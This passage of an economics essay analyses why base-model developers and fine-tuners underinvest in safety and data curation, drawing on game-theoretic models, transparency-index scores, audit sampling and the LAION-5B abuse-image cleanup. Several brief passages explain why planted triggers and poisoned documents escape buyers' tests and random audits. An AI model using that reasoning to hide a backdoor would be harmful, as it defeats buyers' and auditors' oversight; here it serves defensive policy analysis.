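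The developer may spend too little on safety because each firm pays the full cost of its own work but receives only part of the revenue. If the developer's share of revenue, δ, is 20%, the developer ignores 80 cents of every dollar its work brings in, and the fine-tuner ignores 20 cents of every dollar its own work brings in.

A promise to contribute more would not hold. Suppose the firms split the revenue equally and each promises to contribute 1/2, which would earn each of them 0.25. Once the developer has contributed its 1/2, the fine-tuner can earn 0.31 by contributing only 1/4, which leaves the developer with 0.13. A developer that expects this will also contribute less, and both end up with 0.19. Laufer and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does what is best for itself and both come out worse than if they had cooperated. They suggest this is one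 reason some firms call for binding safety rules. A contract that specified how much work each firm must do would also solve the problem, if each could check that the other had done it.

Sharing revenue between the base-model developer and a fine-tuner can't solve the underspending on safety. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that when team members divide everything the team earns among themselves, no division leads them all to work as hard as would be best for the team. Each firm would have to receive all the extra revenue from its own effort, which is impossible when they share that revenue. An outsider can get around this, for example by keeping the revenue whenever the team misses its target.

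Bargaining over the share does help somewhat when one firm can improve safety at lower cost. If the fine-tuner's costs are half the developer's, even a developer that could dictate terms would take only two thirds of the revenue, because a fine-tuner with no share would do nothing. Similarly, a fine-tuner that could dictate terms but had twice the developer's costs would give the developer a third. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which shares iPhone app revenue with outside programmers because better apps make more money for everyone involved.

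### Ten fine-tuners

The usual case is one developer and many fine-tuners. The figures below are new calculations from the formulas in the 2023 paper and do not appear in the paper itself. In these calculations, r and all the cost factors equal 1, and every fine-tuner has the same share.

With ten fine-tuners, the developer earns revenue from all ten for each unit of upstream safety, so it provides ten times as much safety as it would with one. At a δ of 20%, it chooses a level of 1, while the best level for the eleven firms together is 5. Each fine-tuner adds 0.4 to the level it inherits, when adding 0.5 would be best, so nearly all of the safety shortfall in each fine-tuned model is upstream.

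| Arrangement | Developer's level | Final safety | Profit of each fine-tuner | Profit of all eleven firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer gets 20% of revenue | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.96 | 11.4 |
| Developer gets 50% | 2.5 | 2.75 | 1.31 | 20.6 |
| Developer gets 91%, the best common share for total profit | 4.5 | 4.6 | 0.42 | 25.2 |
| All firms act as one company | 5.0 | 5.5 | – | 27.5 |

The fine-tuners would gain if they all raised the developer's share from 20% to 50%, because the extra upstream work would be worth more to them than the revenue they gave up. But if only one did so, the developer would raise its level of upstream work only from 1 to 1.15, since nine tenths of its customers would still pay the old share. That fine-tuner's profit would drop from 0.96 to 0.64. Each fine-tuner does best by letting the others pay, which is another form of the free-riding problem in the earlier example.

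In this game, the developer always does a fraction δ of the ideal amount of upstream work, however many fine-tuners it has. More fine-tuners lead it to do more work, but the ideal amount grows in the same proportion.

The same holds if some of the work does not survive fine-tuning. If only half of every upstream improvement reaches the final product, the developer in the 20% case lowers its level from 1 to 0.5, and the best level falls from 5 to 2.5. Poor durability is a good reason to spend less upstream, but the developer still chooses only a fifth of the best level.

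### A market where fine-tuners top up the model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition among the fine-tuners and gives them a different reason to want safety. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. A traveller asks about cancelling a booking, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers or a regulator fines it. The developer hosts the model and earns only access fees. Tsoy assumes that it pays nothing when there is an accident, because outsiders cannot easily hold it responsible for what other firms do with its model.

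Both sides can make accidents rarer by collecting examples for safety training. If the developer collects n examples and a fine-tuner collects k, the finished model is as safe as one trained on

k + n^ρ

of the fine-tuner's own examples. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general examples transfer to a particular business. At ρ = 0.5, n^ρ is the square root of n, so 100 of the developer's examples are worth ten that a travel agency collected from its own customers. The cost of accidents falls as the total rises, but by less each time.

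The developer first collects its data, then bargains with each fine-tuner over the fee. The fine-tuners then collect their own data before competing for customers.

A fine-tuner collects safety examples until one more would cost more than the accidents it prevents. This sets a target for the total, regardless of how many examples came from upstream. A fine-tuner that wants 30 examples collects 25 if it inherits 5 from the developer, and 20 if it inherits 10. As long as the developer provides fewer than the target, its work saves fine-tuners money but doesn't make the final product safer.

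The developer gets back part of that saving through its fees, depending on its bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. With a flat subscription and bargaining power of 0.5, the developer can raise a fine-tuner's fee by 50 cents for every dollar that its safety work saves that firm. It cannot charge the full dollar because it has already spent the money on safety by the time they bargain, and the fine-tuner could do without the model.

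Take 20 fine-tuners, a ρ of 0.5, equal data costs for everyone, subscription fees and bargaining power of 0.5. Together the fine-tuners save 20√n examples when the developer collects n. The next example upstream is worth collecting as long as it saves more than one example downstream, which is true until n reaches 100. But the developer receives only half of the saving, 10√n, and for that it is worth going only as far as 25. (Both totals include one unit for the safety that Tsoy assumes a model has before any extra training.)

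The fine-tuners make up the difference at a higher total cost. Another 75 examples upstream would save each of the 20 firms 5 examples, or 100 in all, so the industry collects 25 more than it needs to. This adds about 5% to the total bill if each firm's target is 30, and about a quarter if the target is 10. The fine-tuners would willingly pay for the extra upstream work together, but each negotiates its own fee, and those negotiations give them no way to pool their money. Tsoy mentions a subsidy to the developer, partly financed by a tax on the firms, as one remedy.

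Subscription fees give the developer a larger part of the saving than per-use fees, which Qian and colleagues describe as the usual way hosts charge for fine-tuned models. A per-use fee makes every sale more expensive for the fine-tuner, which then loses customers to its rivals, so the fee costs the fine-tuner more than the developer gains. Tsoy's formulas imply that in the same example, with products halfway between unrelated and identical, the developer would collect about 15 examples under a per-use fee instead of 25.

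### Whether fine-tuners can make up the difference

The two models differ on whether an upstream safety shortfall reaches customers because they make different assumptions about costs and benefits. In the Laufer game, each additional unit of safety brings in the same revenue but costs more than the last. A fine-tuner that inherits a less safe model has no more reason than before to work on it, so the whole shortfall passes through to the customer. Tsoy's market instead assumes that each additional example costs the same but prevents less harm than the last. This gives a fine-tuner that inherits fewer examples reason to add exactly the number missing, which leaves customers with no shortfall.

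Both assumptions keep the mathematics manageable, and neither paper estimates them from data. A real firm probably falls between these extremes, with both rising costs and falling benefits, and would then make up only part of the shortfall. The extremes are still useful because different kinds of upstream work come close to one or the other.

Tsoy's assumptions suit problems that further training can fix. The paper lists toxicity, unqualified advice and help with misconduct, and it refers to the training that developers do after pretraining. The evidence on refusals and some of the evidence on bias suggest that fine-tuners can do much of this work themselves. If the developer does too little of it, the likely result is duplicated spending. Twenty firms might each pay to screen their own examples or teach their own models to refuse, when the developer could have done part of that work once.

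Rights clearance and planted triggers are different, because a fine-tuner can do little or nothing about the base data. This is like making c₁ in the Laufer game so large that the fine-tuner adds no safety. With one fine-tuner and a δ of 20%, final safety is then 0.1, a fifth of the best level of 0.5. Dangerous knowledge can belong to either group, depending on whether the fine-tuner publishes its model's parameters.

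Whether a problem gets fixed downstream depends on the fine-tuner as well as the harm. Laufer and colleagues sort fine-tuners into contributors, who improve the model before selling it; free-riders, who sell it as it is; and abstainers, who don't use it. A firm becomes a free-rider if it can sell the unimproved model at a profit and even the first small improvement would cost more than the firm's share of the revenue that improvement would add. No firm does this in the quadratic example, because the first improvement costs almost nothing. In practice, a small company may have to hire a specialist before it can make any improvement, so it could pass on to its customers a problem that a large competitor using the same base model fixes.

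Topping up also stops in Tsoy's market when there are many fine-tuners. Each new firm raises the return on upstream work, and eventually the developer covers the whole target itself. In the subscription example, with a target of 10, this happens at 40 firms. Beyond that point, any shortfall does make the product less safe, because no fine-tuner is already collecting data and able to compensate by collecting slightly more.

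### Reasons for a developer to spend more

The number of fine-tuners matters more for real filters than it does in the Laufer game. In that game the developer can do any amount of safety work, so there is always a little more worth doing, but a filter is closer to a single purchase. The $10 million filter in the earlier example lost money with ten fine-tuners and a δ of 20%. With 34 fine-tuners, the developer would buy it, which would eliminate the shortfall.

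Many filters are also far cheaper than that. At the prices in the previous section, filtering a dataset the size of Apertus's for one topic would cost at most $277,000 in machine time. A developer with a 20% share would recover this cost if downstream revenue rose by about $1.4 million, a small amount for a widely used model. This weakens the case that revenue sharing keeps developers from running cheap filters.

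However, it assumes that customers will pay extra for a safer model. They may pay more for one that insults fewer people, but hardly any would pay more for one that knows less about dangerous viruses, because that benefit goes to the public. Even a δ of 100% would therefore not cover the cost of filtering out that information.

Developers that sell their own products have a larger stake in safety. OpenAI, for example, sells ChatGPT as well as access to its models. A developer keeps all the revenue from its own product, so if that product brings in half of final revenue and the developer gets 20% of the rest, its average share is 60%. In the Laufer game, it would then do 60% of the ideal amount of work instead of 20%. But the developer may protect its own product with filters on prompts and outputs, which don't protect a fine-tuner that uses the base model elsewhere.

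Safety work can also recover its cost by improving performance. In the 2025 version of the Laufer game, firms invest in both safety and performance, and work on one can change the cost of the other. When it raises that cost, firms there do less of both, and if the effect is strong enough they invest in only one. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* and ordinary quality filtering suggest that this conflict is often weak. But a developer has much less reason to drop large amounts of useful text, or to leave out copyrighted books that would improve the model.

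Some developers also act for reasons that neither model includes. The Apertus developers collect no revenue from the Ticino translation tool, so in the Laufer game they would do no safety work for it. In fact, they did a great deal of safety work, using public money. This example is only weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that a developer's revenue share may be a poor guide to its safety spending.

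Reputation could make a commercial developer behave as if its share were larger, but only if people connect the harm with the base model. When a travel agency's chatbot gives bad advice, the traveller blames the agency, which may be unable to trace the fault to the base model. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace. Copyright is an exception, because authors who find their books in a training set know whom to sue. Reputation is therefore likely to work best for faults visible in the base model, and badly for those that appear only after fine-tuning.

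### What competition does

Competition can make fine-tuners spend more on safety than is good for the industry. In Tsoy's market, a travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from other agencies. The agency gains from the sales it takes, but the other agencies' losses cancel out that gain for the industry as a whole. With 20 firms, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and accident costs that halve when the data doubles, Tsoy's formulas give a target about 2.7 times as high as the one that would maximise total profit.

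This overspending is measured from the industry's point of view, which leaves out what customers gain from the lower prices that follow from lower costs. With those gains included, the fine-tuners' target is only about 8% too high. Tsoy calls this wider measure market welfare. It still leaves out the harm customers suffer in accidents that isn't covered by fines. Including that harm usually strengthens the case for safety spending, but not always, because safer products cost less to supply and sell more, and higher sales bring more of the accidents that no training can prevent.

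Competition can also leave fine-tuners with less to spend. In Tsoy's market, the target falls as more firms enter, because each one sells less and has less to gain from lower costs. Qian and colleagues find something similar in a model of general product quality with a hosted developer and two competing firms. When the firms compete harder on price, they earn less from each improvement, so they have less reason to invest in fine-tuning. Competition on quality is better for customers, but it lowers the fine-tuners' profits and raises the developer's.

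Competition among fine-tuners does little to increase the developer's safety work. Under subscription fees, as long as the fine-tuners in Tsoy's model are still adding their own data, the amount the developer collects does not depend on how closely they compete. Under per-use fees, the developer collects less as competition gets closer. With 20 firms whose products are nearly interchangeable (0.9 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), it collects about 8 examples, compared with 15 at the midpoint of the scale. The best level is 100.

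The result changes again when there are 40 similar firms that have stopped collecting data because the developer now covers their whole target. With the same subscription fees and bargaining power of 0.5, the developer spends more than would maximise the industry's profit, because it is paid for helping each firm take sales from the others. It still spends less than would maximise market welfare. The developer therefore underinvests if spending is judged by market welfare, but not if it is judged by industry profit.

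The effect of competition among developers is harder to judge. Tsoy argues that it would lower fees without changing safety spending. A developer has to charge less when the fine-tuner could use a rival model, but another unit of safety still raises the fee by as much as before. This argument assumes that switching is difficult. If fine-tuners could change developers freely, fees would fall until developers earned nothing from serving them. The argument also leaves out the time that testing takes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Since testing a filter takes much longer than running it, the delay may deter developers more than the machine time does.

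### Harm that neither model prices

In both models, safety matters because it brings somebody in the supply chain higher sales or fewer fines. The models therefore include D and F from the first section but leave out most of T, the gain to third parties such as the patients in the sepsis example. This omission biases their estimates of the shortfall downward.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers smaller errors that become steadily rarer as training data grows, and it assumes accidents are common enough that a firm can weigh their cost against the cost of another training example. A filter against weapons-related biology protects against an event that may never happen and whose damage no fine-tuner could pay for. The result that firms make up for what the developer leaves undone should therefore not be applied to such a filter.

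The other assumptions matter mainly for the size of the effect. In Tsoy's game, the fine-tuners are all alike, the base model changes their costs only slightly, and no firm gains enough from it to drive the others out of business. Both games also assume that everyone knows everyone's costs and can tell how safe the developer's model is. Neither paper compares its predictions with what developers and fine-tuners spend, so the figures of 1 against 5 and 25 against 100 illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of any real market.

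There is also an externality between developers. A developer that works out how to build a good filter pays for the experts and the failed attempts, and its competitors can copy the method once it is public. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such spillovers, together with large upfront costs, probably lead to too little exploratory safety research. A developer that waits for someone else to do this work pays only to run the filter, which in *Deep Ignorance* cost far less than developing it. The shortfall in spending is therefore likely to be larger for inventing filters than for running them.

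## Why buyers struggle to reward good data

Fine-tuners mostly can't tell how safe a developer's model is, although Laufer and colleagues and Tsoy all assume they can. They get a base model either as a file of parameters or as a service on the developer's servers, and neither lets them inspect the trillions of words it was trained on. So a developer that spends more on curation may not get a higher price for its model, even from customers who would benefit.

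### Two base models that look alike

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained this problem using the example of used cars. Only the owner knows whether a car is good, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars on offer, and buyers then lower their offers. In the extreme case, nobody sells a good car, although many buyers would have paid a fair price for one.

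The argument carries over to base models, except that developers choose the quality of what they sell. Suppose two developers have ten customers each, and their models do equally well on every test a customer can run. One developer buys the hypothetical $10 million filter from the first section. The filter costs $1 million per customer and makes the model worth $1.5 million more to each customer.

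| Per customer | Curated model | Uncurated model |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the fine-tuner | $5.5 million | $4 million |
| Cost of curation | $1 million | – |
| Highest price if buyers can tell the models apart | $5.5 million | $4 million |
| What the developer keeps after paying for curation | $4.5 million | $4 million |
| Highest price if buyers can't tell, and expect half of all models to be curated | $4.75 million | $4.75 million |
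| What the developer keeps after paying for curation | $3.75 million | $4.75 million |

If buyers can tell the models apart, the careful developer earns $500,000 more per customer than its rival, but if they can't, it earns $1 million less and would do better to drop the filter. Buyers who foresee this will pay no more than $4 million for either model, so neither developer curates. The careful developer and its customers miss out on the $5 million they could have gained between them, and outsiders suffer the $3 million of harm that the filter would have prevented.

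This problem is separate from revenue sharing. The developer in the example could have charged for the whole benefit if its customers had been able to see it.

Real markets are less bleak than the example because developers also curate data to improve performance, which buyers can measure, and to protect their own products. Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can help buyers cope with hidden quality, but a brand helps little when customers can't trace a fault to the base model.

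### What tests of the finished model can reveal

A fine-tuner can clearly detect some effects of data curation by testing a model before building on it. The biology questions in *Deep Ignorance* distinguished the filtered models from the unfiltered one, and a fine-tuner could put similar questions to any base model. But fine-tuners have little reason to run such a test when the public gets most of the benefit of a good result.

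The faults that could harm the fine-tuner most are harder to find. A test for a planted trigger has to contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows. If a model recites pages of a novel, it evidently learned from a copy, but it may have learned from a pirated copy even if it recites nothing. Bias and unsafe output are moderately hard to detect because the result depends on the prompts, as it did in Friedrich and colleagues' work on image generators.

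Buyers can also miss rare faults despite a reasonable amount of testing. A fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 conversations. In a product that handles a million conversations, it will appear about 100 times. By then the fine-tuner has built its product around the model and would have to repeat much of its work to switch. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety and testing report that accompanied the model, OpenAI warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

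Tests can even reward careless curation. If test questions and their answers are in the training data, the model may score well because it has seen them before. A developer that removes them gets a more accurate score, which may be lower. A buyer could correct for this if developers measured and published the overlap, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it examined did so adequately.

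### How much developers disclose

The index is an annual scorecard of what companies publish about their models. Its 2025 edition has 100 indicators, each worth one point, and 20 of them concern data. Twelve cover how the company acquired the data, three cover how it processed the data, and five cover the data's properties (such as size and mix of languages) and whether outsiders can examine or reproduce it.

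Wan's team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports about themselves, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two team members independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond with corrections and new information, and their responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

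The average score on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may come from a harder test, since 55 indicators were new and the team had tightened others. But companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

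The scores for data acquisition and data properties were as follows.

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

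Without IBM, the averages would be 25% and 8%. These scores measure disclosure, so a buyer has no way of knowing whether a company that scores well has accurately described poor data, or whether a silent company has curated its data with great care.

Published accounts of safety filtering give just as little detail. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some developers reported filtering data for safety, as OpenAI did for its open-weight gpt-oss models. None of them described their methods, how much data they removed or exactly how this changed the model's abilities. More recent documents add little. The data section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it mentions is reducing personal information. Anthropic listed deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods in the Claude Fable 5 card.

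In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires, OpenAI reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text and named one public dataset, Common Crawl. It wrote that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files, but did not say how much it removed. It ticked "other", rather than yes or no, when asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rights holders, and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to non-public content. A fine-tuner worried about copyright would learn from this that OpenAI respects robots.txt and screens out some pirate sites, but not which books or newspapers are in the data.

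Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that summaries of training data won't make companies accountable as long as their practices, standards and reasons stay hidden. For a buyer, the missing standard is the main problem, because a developer could truthfully write "filtered for safety" whether it removed 8% of its documents or only a handful.

Open-weight developers are only somewhat more forthcoming. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. Apertus shows that a developer can publish one, but Belotti still got the copyright status of its data wrong, so publication alone does not ensure that readers understand the data.

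### Why careful developers stay quiet

A developer with clean data has a reason to publish details about it. If the best developers did, buyers would become suspicious of the rest, and the next best would have to follow. In theory, only developers with the worst data would stay silent.

Few developers disclose details about their training data, probably because disclosure is risky even for careful ones. Authors can use a list of sources to decide whom to sue, and competitors can use it to decide what to copy. Buyers also can't check most of what a developer claims, so a careless developer can describe its data in the same reassuring terms as a careful one. Because so few developers disclose, buyers can infer very little from a developer's silence.

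These pressures don't fully explain the scores. Wan and colleagues point out that IBM faces the same industry conditions but disclosed everything they asked about its data, computing and costs, which they see as a sign that companies have a choice. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, and the four companies that do so earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources that go into a model. Wan's team suggests that business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, and therefore ask for assurances that consumers wouldn't know how to use.

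IBM advertises its Granite models by contrasting them with models trained on pirated data. It told Wan's team that Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pretraining run. So at least one company spends heavily on data and expects customers to care, though "data processing" surely includes much work unrelated to safety.

This is suggestive but thin evidence that some buyers reward good data. It comes from four companies, one of which, Amazon, disclosed little about its data, and it includes no prices or sales. The popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models among fine-tuners is evidence against it, since Alibaba scored only 17% and 20% on the two data measures. Fine-tuners who choose Qwen may well prefer documented data when everything else is equal, but they evidently don't require it.

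### The case for secret filters

Secrecy can also be useful. If developers had to publish each new filter, competitors would get it too, which could leave developers with even less reason to invent one.

Publishing a filter's details can also help people evade it. Someone with the keyword list from *Deep Ignorance* could get text past the filter by choosing other words. O'Brien's team could be fairly open because it was filtering harmless material as a stand-in for dangerous material. A developer that filters dangerous material has more to keep secret, including its labelled examples, which would amount to a collection of hazardous documents.

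These are good reasons to withhold a keyword list, a classifier or a set of examples. They are much weaker reasons to withhold what a buyer most needs to know: the topics the developer filtered, the share of documents it removed and the effect on test scores. Wan and colleagues found a similar distinction in computer security. Eight of the 13 companies describe how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

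Withholding details of training data for fear of copyright claims is harder to defend as a public benefit. The secrecy protects the developer but harms authors, as well as any fine-tuner that would have avoided the model had it known what was in the data.

### Letting an auditor look

An outside auditor could examine the data in confidence and publish only the findings, which would meet most objections about trade secrets and evasion. Few developers allow anything like this. One of the index's indicators is whether a third party has direct access to the data, and at least 11 of the 13 companies got no point for it.

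An audit based on random sampling can measure common faults but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 random documents from the roughly 410 million in the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining set. If 1% of all documents contain unwanted biology, the sample will include about 100 of them, enough for a decent estimate of the share. But if an attacker has planted 250 poisoned documents, the auditor has only about a 0.6% chance of seeing even one, and would still have to recognise it.

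Software can instead search the whole collection for about what the original filtering cost, but it would find only the kinds of material it was built to recognise. The auditor would also need proof that the developer trained on the dataset it handed over and not on a dirtier version.

Timing also makes training data hard to audit. OpenAI reported that some of GPT-6 Astra's training data dated from as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model went on sale in the EU. An audit of the complete dataset would have to be finished within those four weeks, or it would delay the release.

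Somebody would have to pay for the audit, and fine-tuners would be tempted to free-ride, as with the filter itself. The developer could pay, but it would then be choosing its own auditor and might favour a lenient one. Without an agreed standard for adequate curation, a lenient audit would be hard to spot.

### Paying for results

A fine-tuner could skip inspecting the data and pay according to how well the model performs. A revenue share roughly does this, but it works poorly for faults that rarely affect sales or affect them only years later.

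A bonus for avoiding failure must be large if curation only slightly lowers the chance of failure. Suppose curation costs the developer $1 million per customer and lowers the chance of a serious failure during the contract from 2% to 1%. The fine-tuner can't observe the curation, so it promises a bonus if no failure occurs. Curating raises the developer's chance of getting the bonus by one percentage point, so the bonus must be at least $100 million to justify the work. If the developer curates, the fine-tuner would pay that bonus 99 times out of 100. If curation lowered the chance of failure from 40% to 10%, a bonus of about $3.3 million would be enough. The fine-tuner could avoid the bonus by making the developer pay after a failure, but that is a form of warranty, which the developer may refuse to give.

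Economists have begun to study such contracts for a related problem, in which an AI provider secretly answers requests with a cheaper model than the customer paid for. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) shows how the cost of checking can use up the gain from good work. In one example, good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, while poor work costs nothing and is worth nothing. Checking which one the customer received costs another 1. The customer pays 1 for the work and 1 for the check, which cancels the gain of 1 that the work created.

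One proposed remedy is to start with a cheap check and pay for a thorough one only when the first result justifies it. A fine-tuner could apply this by running automated tests for bias and commissioning an expert review if the results looked odd. This helps only if the cheap check is informative, and cheap checks usually reveal almost nothing about planted triggers or missing copyright permissions.

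The customer's freedom to leave also makes good service harder to reward. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, consider a contract that pays only if every task succeeds. If the customer leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid, so it has no reason to use the better model. Paying for each success can also fail if the customer leaves after the first one. In the team's data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 1.2 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost about 3.4 times as much to run, so under such a contract a provider would do better by supplying the cheaper model until it succeeded. The team designed contracts that work whenever the customer leaves, but these require a larger maximum payment when good and bad service are harder to tell apart.

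Data curation is a harder case than either paper covers. A provider chooses a model for every request, so the customer has many chances to measure the difference. A developer curates its data once, usually before meeting the customer, and the fine-tuner then changes the model with its own data. When something goes wrong, each can blame the other's data. A fine-tuner that downloads an open-weight model for free also has no payment to make conditional on results.

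## Free datasets and open-weight models

Some of the most widely used datasets and models are free. Their makers can't charge more when they improve the data, so the bargaining in Tsoy's market doesn't happen, and in the Laufer game a developer with a δ of zero does no safety work. Yet people clean free datasets, and companies give away models that cost them millions. Their reasons affect how much curation they will pay for.

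### An archive that leaves filtering to others

The web archive behind Apertus comes from Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, after leaving Google, because he worried that Google's store of data could give the company a monopoly on innovation. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, the archive had supplied more than 80% of the model's training tokens, and Common Crawl had one employee. Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* reports that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to October 2023 were trained on Common Crawl data.

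Common Crawl deliberately does almost no curation. Its director told Baack (2024), in an interview for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, that someone measuring hate speech in a country needs the hate speech left in, and that "it's sort of up to the downstream user to do content classification." The main exception is spam, because networks of junk pages can trap the crawler.

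This is a reasonable division of labour, since historians, linguists and AI developers need different things from the same archive. But the organisations that used the data next did not filter it very carefully either. Baack found that many model builders reused or recreated a handful of filtered versions, especially C4, from Google, and Pile-CC, from the research group EleutherAI. Google dropped every page that contained a word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities. The list targeted pornography, but using it also removed harmless pages from LGBTQIA+ communities. EleutherAI trained a classifier to score pages by their similarity to those that Reddit users had upvoted at least three times, then set the cut-off to get the amount of text it needed.

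Both organisations filtered the archive to train their own models, and had little reason to revise the filters afterwards. Others kept using the filtered data, partly so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. BigScience, a research collaboration that set out in 2021 to build more open models, included a filtered version of Common Crawl for this reason.

Baack relied on published papers rather than interviews for the builders' side. Newer collections such as FineWeb have appeared since, but the arrangement is still much the same. An organisation filters the archive for its own purposes and gives the result away, so everyone else gets whatever filtering that organisation needed.

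### Who pays for Common Crawl

Elbaz's family foundation gave Common Crawl $1.86 million between 2020 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, and Amazon hosts the archive for free. The grants total less than 1% of the cost of building one leading model.

AI companies have begun to contribute to Common Crawl. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave it $250,000 in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Cause IQ's *Commoncrawl Foundation* shows that Common Crawl took in $1.3 million and spent $600,000 that year, so the two donations made up nearly two fifths of its income and could have covered most of its spending. According to News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), donors linked to AI companies or data brokers gave over 60% of the money donated in 2024. The Alliance represents publishers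 in dispute with Common Crawl.

In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), described the AI companies' donations as "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 accounts, although the organisation has grown since then. Common Crawl now has about 18 staff and still names the Elbaz foundation as its primary funder.

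Companies therefore sometimes pay voluntarily towards a free good that they use. But their donations help run an archive that leaves curation to its users, and Skrenta says no donor has any control over what the archive collects, publishes or removes.

Common Crawl also leaves most rights clearance to its users. It obeys robots.txt when it crawls, but it can't edit published archive files without breaking them, so it responds to removal requests by leaving the pages out of later crawls and hiding them from its search tools. Some publishers told the News Media Alliance that their removal requests were still unmet after more than two and a half years. Common Crawl's terms also require AI developers to cover its losses if their use of the archive leads to a copyright claim. Leaving out the pages of owners who object may do little harm to a model. Common Crawl cites a 2025 conference paper that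 found almost no loss of general knowledge in models whose developers had respected such opt-outs.

### The cleaning of LAION-5B

LAION, a nonprofit research organisation, released LAION-5B in 2022. The dataset is a list of 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions, that LAION extracted from Common Crawl and filtered for illegal content before release. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on parts of it. *LAION-5B* (2022) thanks Hugging Face and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI for money and computing, so at least one major beneficiary helped to pay for the dataset.

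In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported that the linked pictures still included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel worked, compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material and did not look at the pictures themselves. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* gives the count as 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

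LAION withdrew the dataset immediately and asked everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. To clean its own copy, LAION used about 16 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and another 3,114 from Thiel (LAION, 2024). Hashes are short codes computed from files or links so that identical ones produce identical codes. LAION compared these with hashes of its own images, which it had computed in 2023 to guard against data poisoning. It removed 2,236 links, as well as others that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information. It also dropped 65 million entries that its software rated as very likely unsafe and that contained suspicious keywords. LAION released the cleaned version on 30 August 2024, eight months after the withdrawal.

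LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, but that bound applies only to material that matched the lists. Hashes of this type change if anyone resizes or re-saves a picture, and no list includes images that nobody has reported.

LAION, two child-protection charities, a university group and a human rights organisation did the cleaning. In its account of the work, LAION names no funder and lists no partner company that had trained an image generator on the data. The most valuable input was the charities' hash lists, which they had built up over years for other reasons. Anyone with a dataset derived from the old version benefits, because they can delete every entry that is missing from the new version without having to find out which links were illegal.

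Checking against existing hash lists would have caught many of the links before release, but a lack of money may not be why LAION didn't do it. LAION had written filters and believed they worked. A dataset builder also could not simply have bought the check without a partnership with the charities that supply the lists. LAION now recommends that other builders get hash lists from these charities.

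The case also shows how much detection depends on outsiders having access to the data. Only about one link in 2.6 million matched, far too few for a random sample to find, but Thiel could search the whole collection because it was public. Outsiders could not have searched the same links in a company's private dataset.

### Models that had already learned from the data

Cleaning the dataset did not fix models already trained on the old version. When LAION published the cleaned version, Thiel called for withdrawing the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The day before, the company Runway had taken down Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older version that the Stanford researchers had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images. Runway described this as a "planned deprecation" of models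 it no longer maintained. A Berkeley researcher had recently asked the company why the model was still available.

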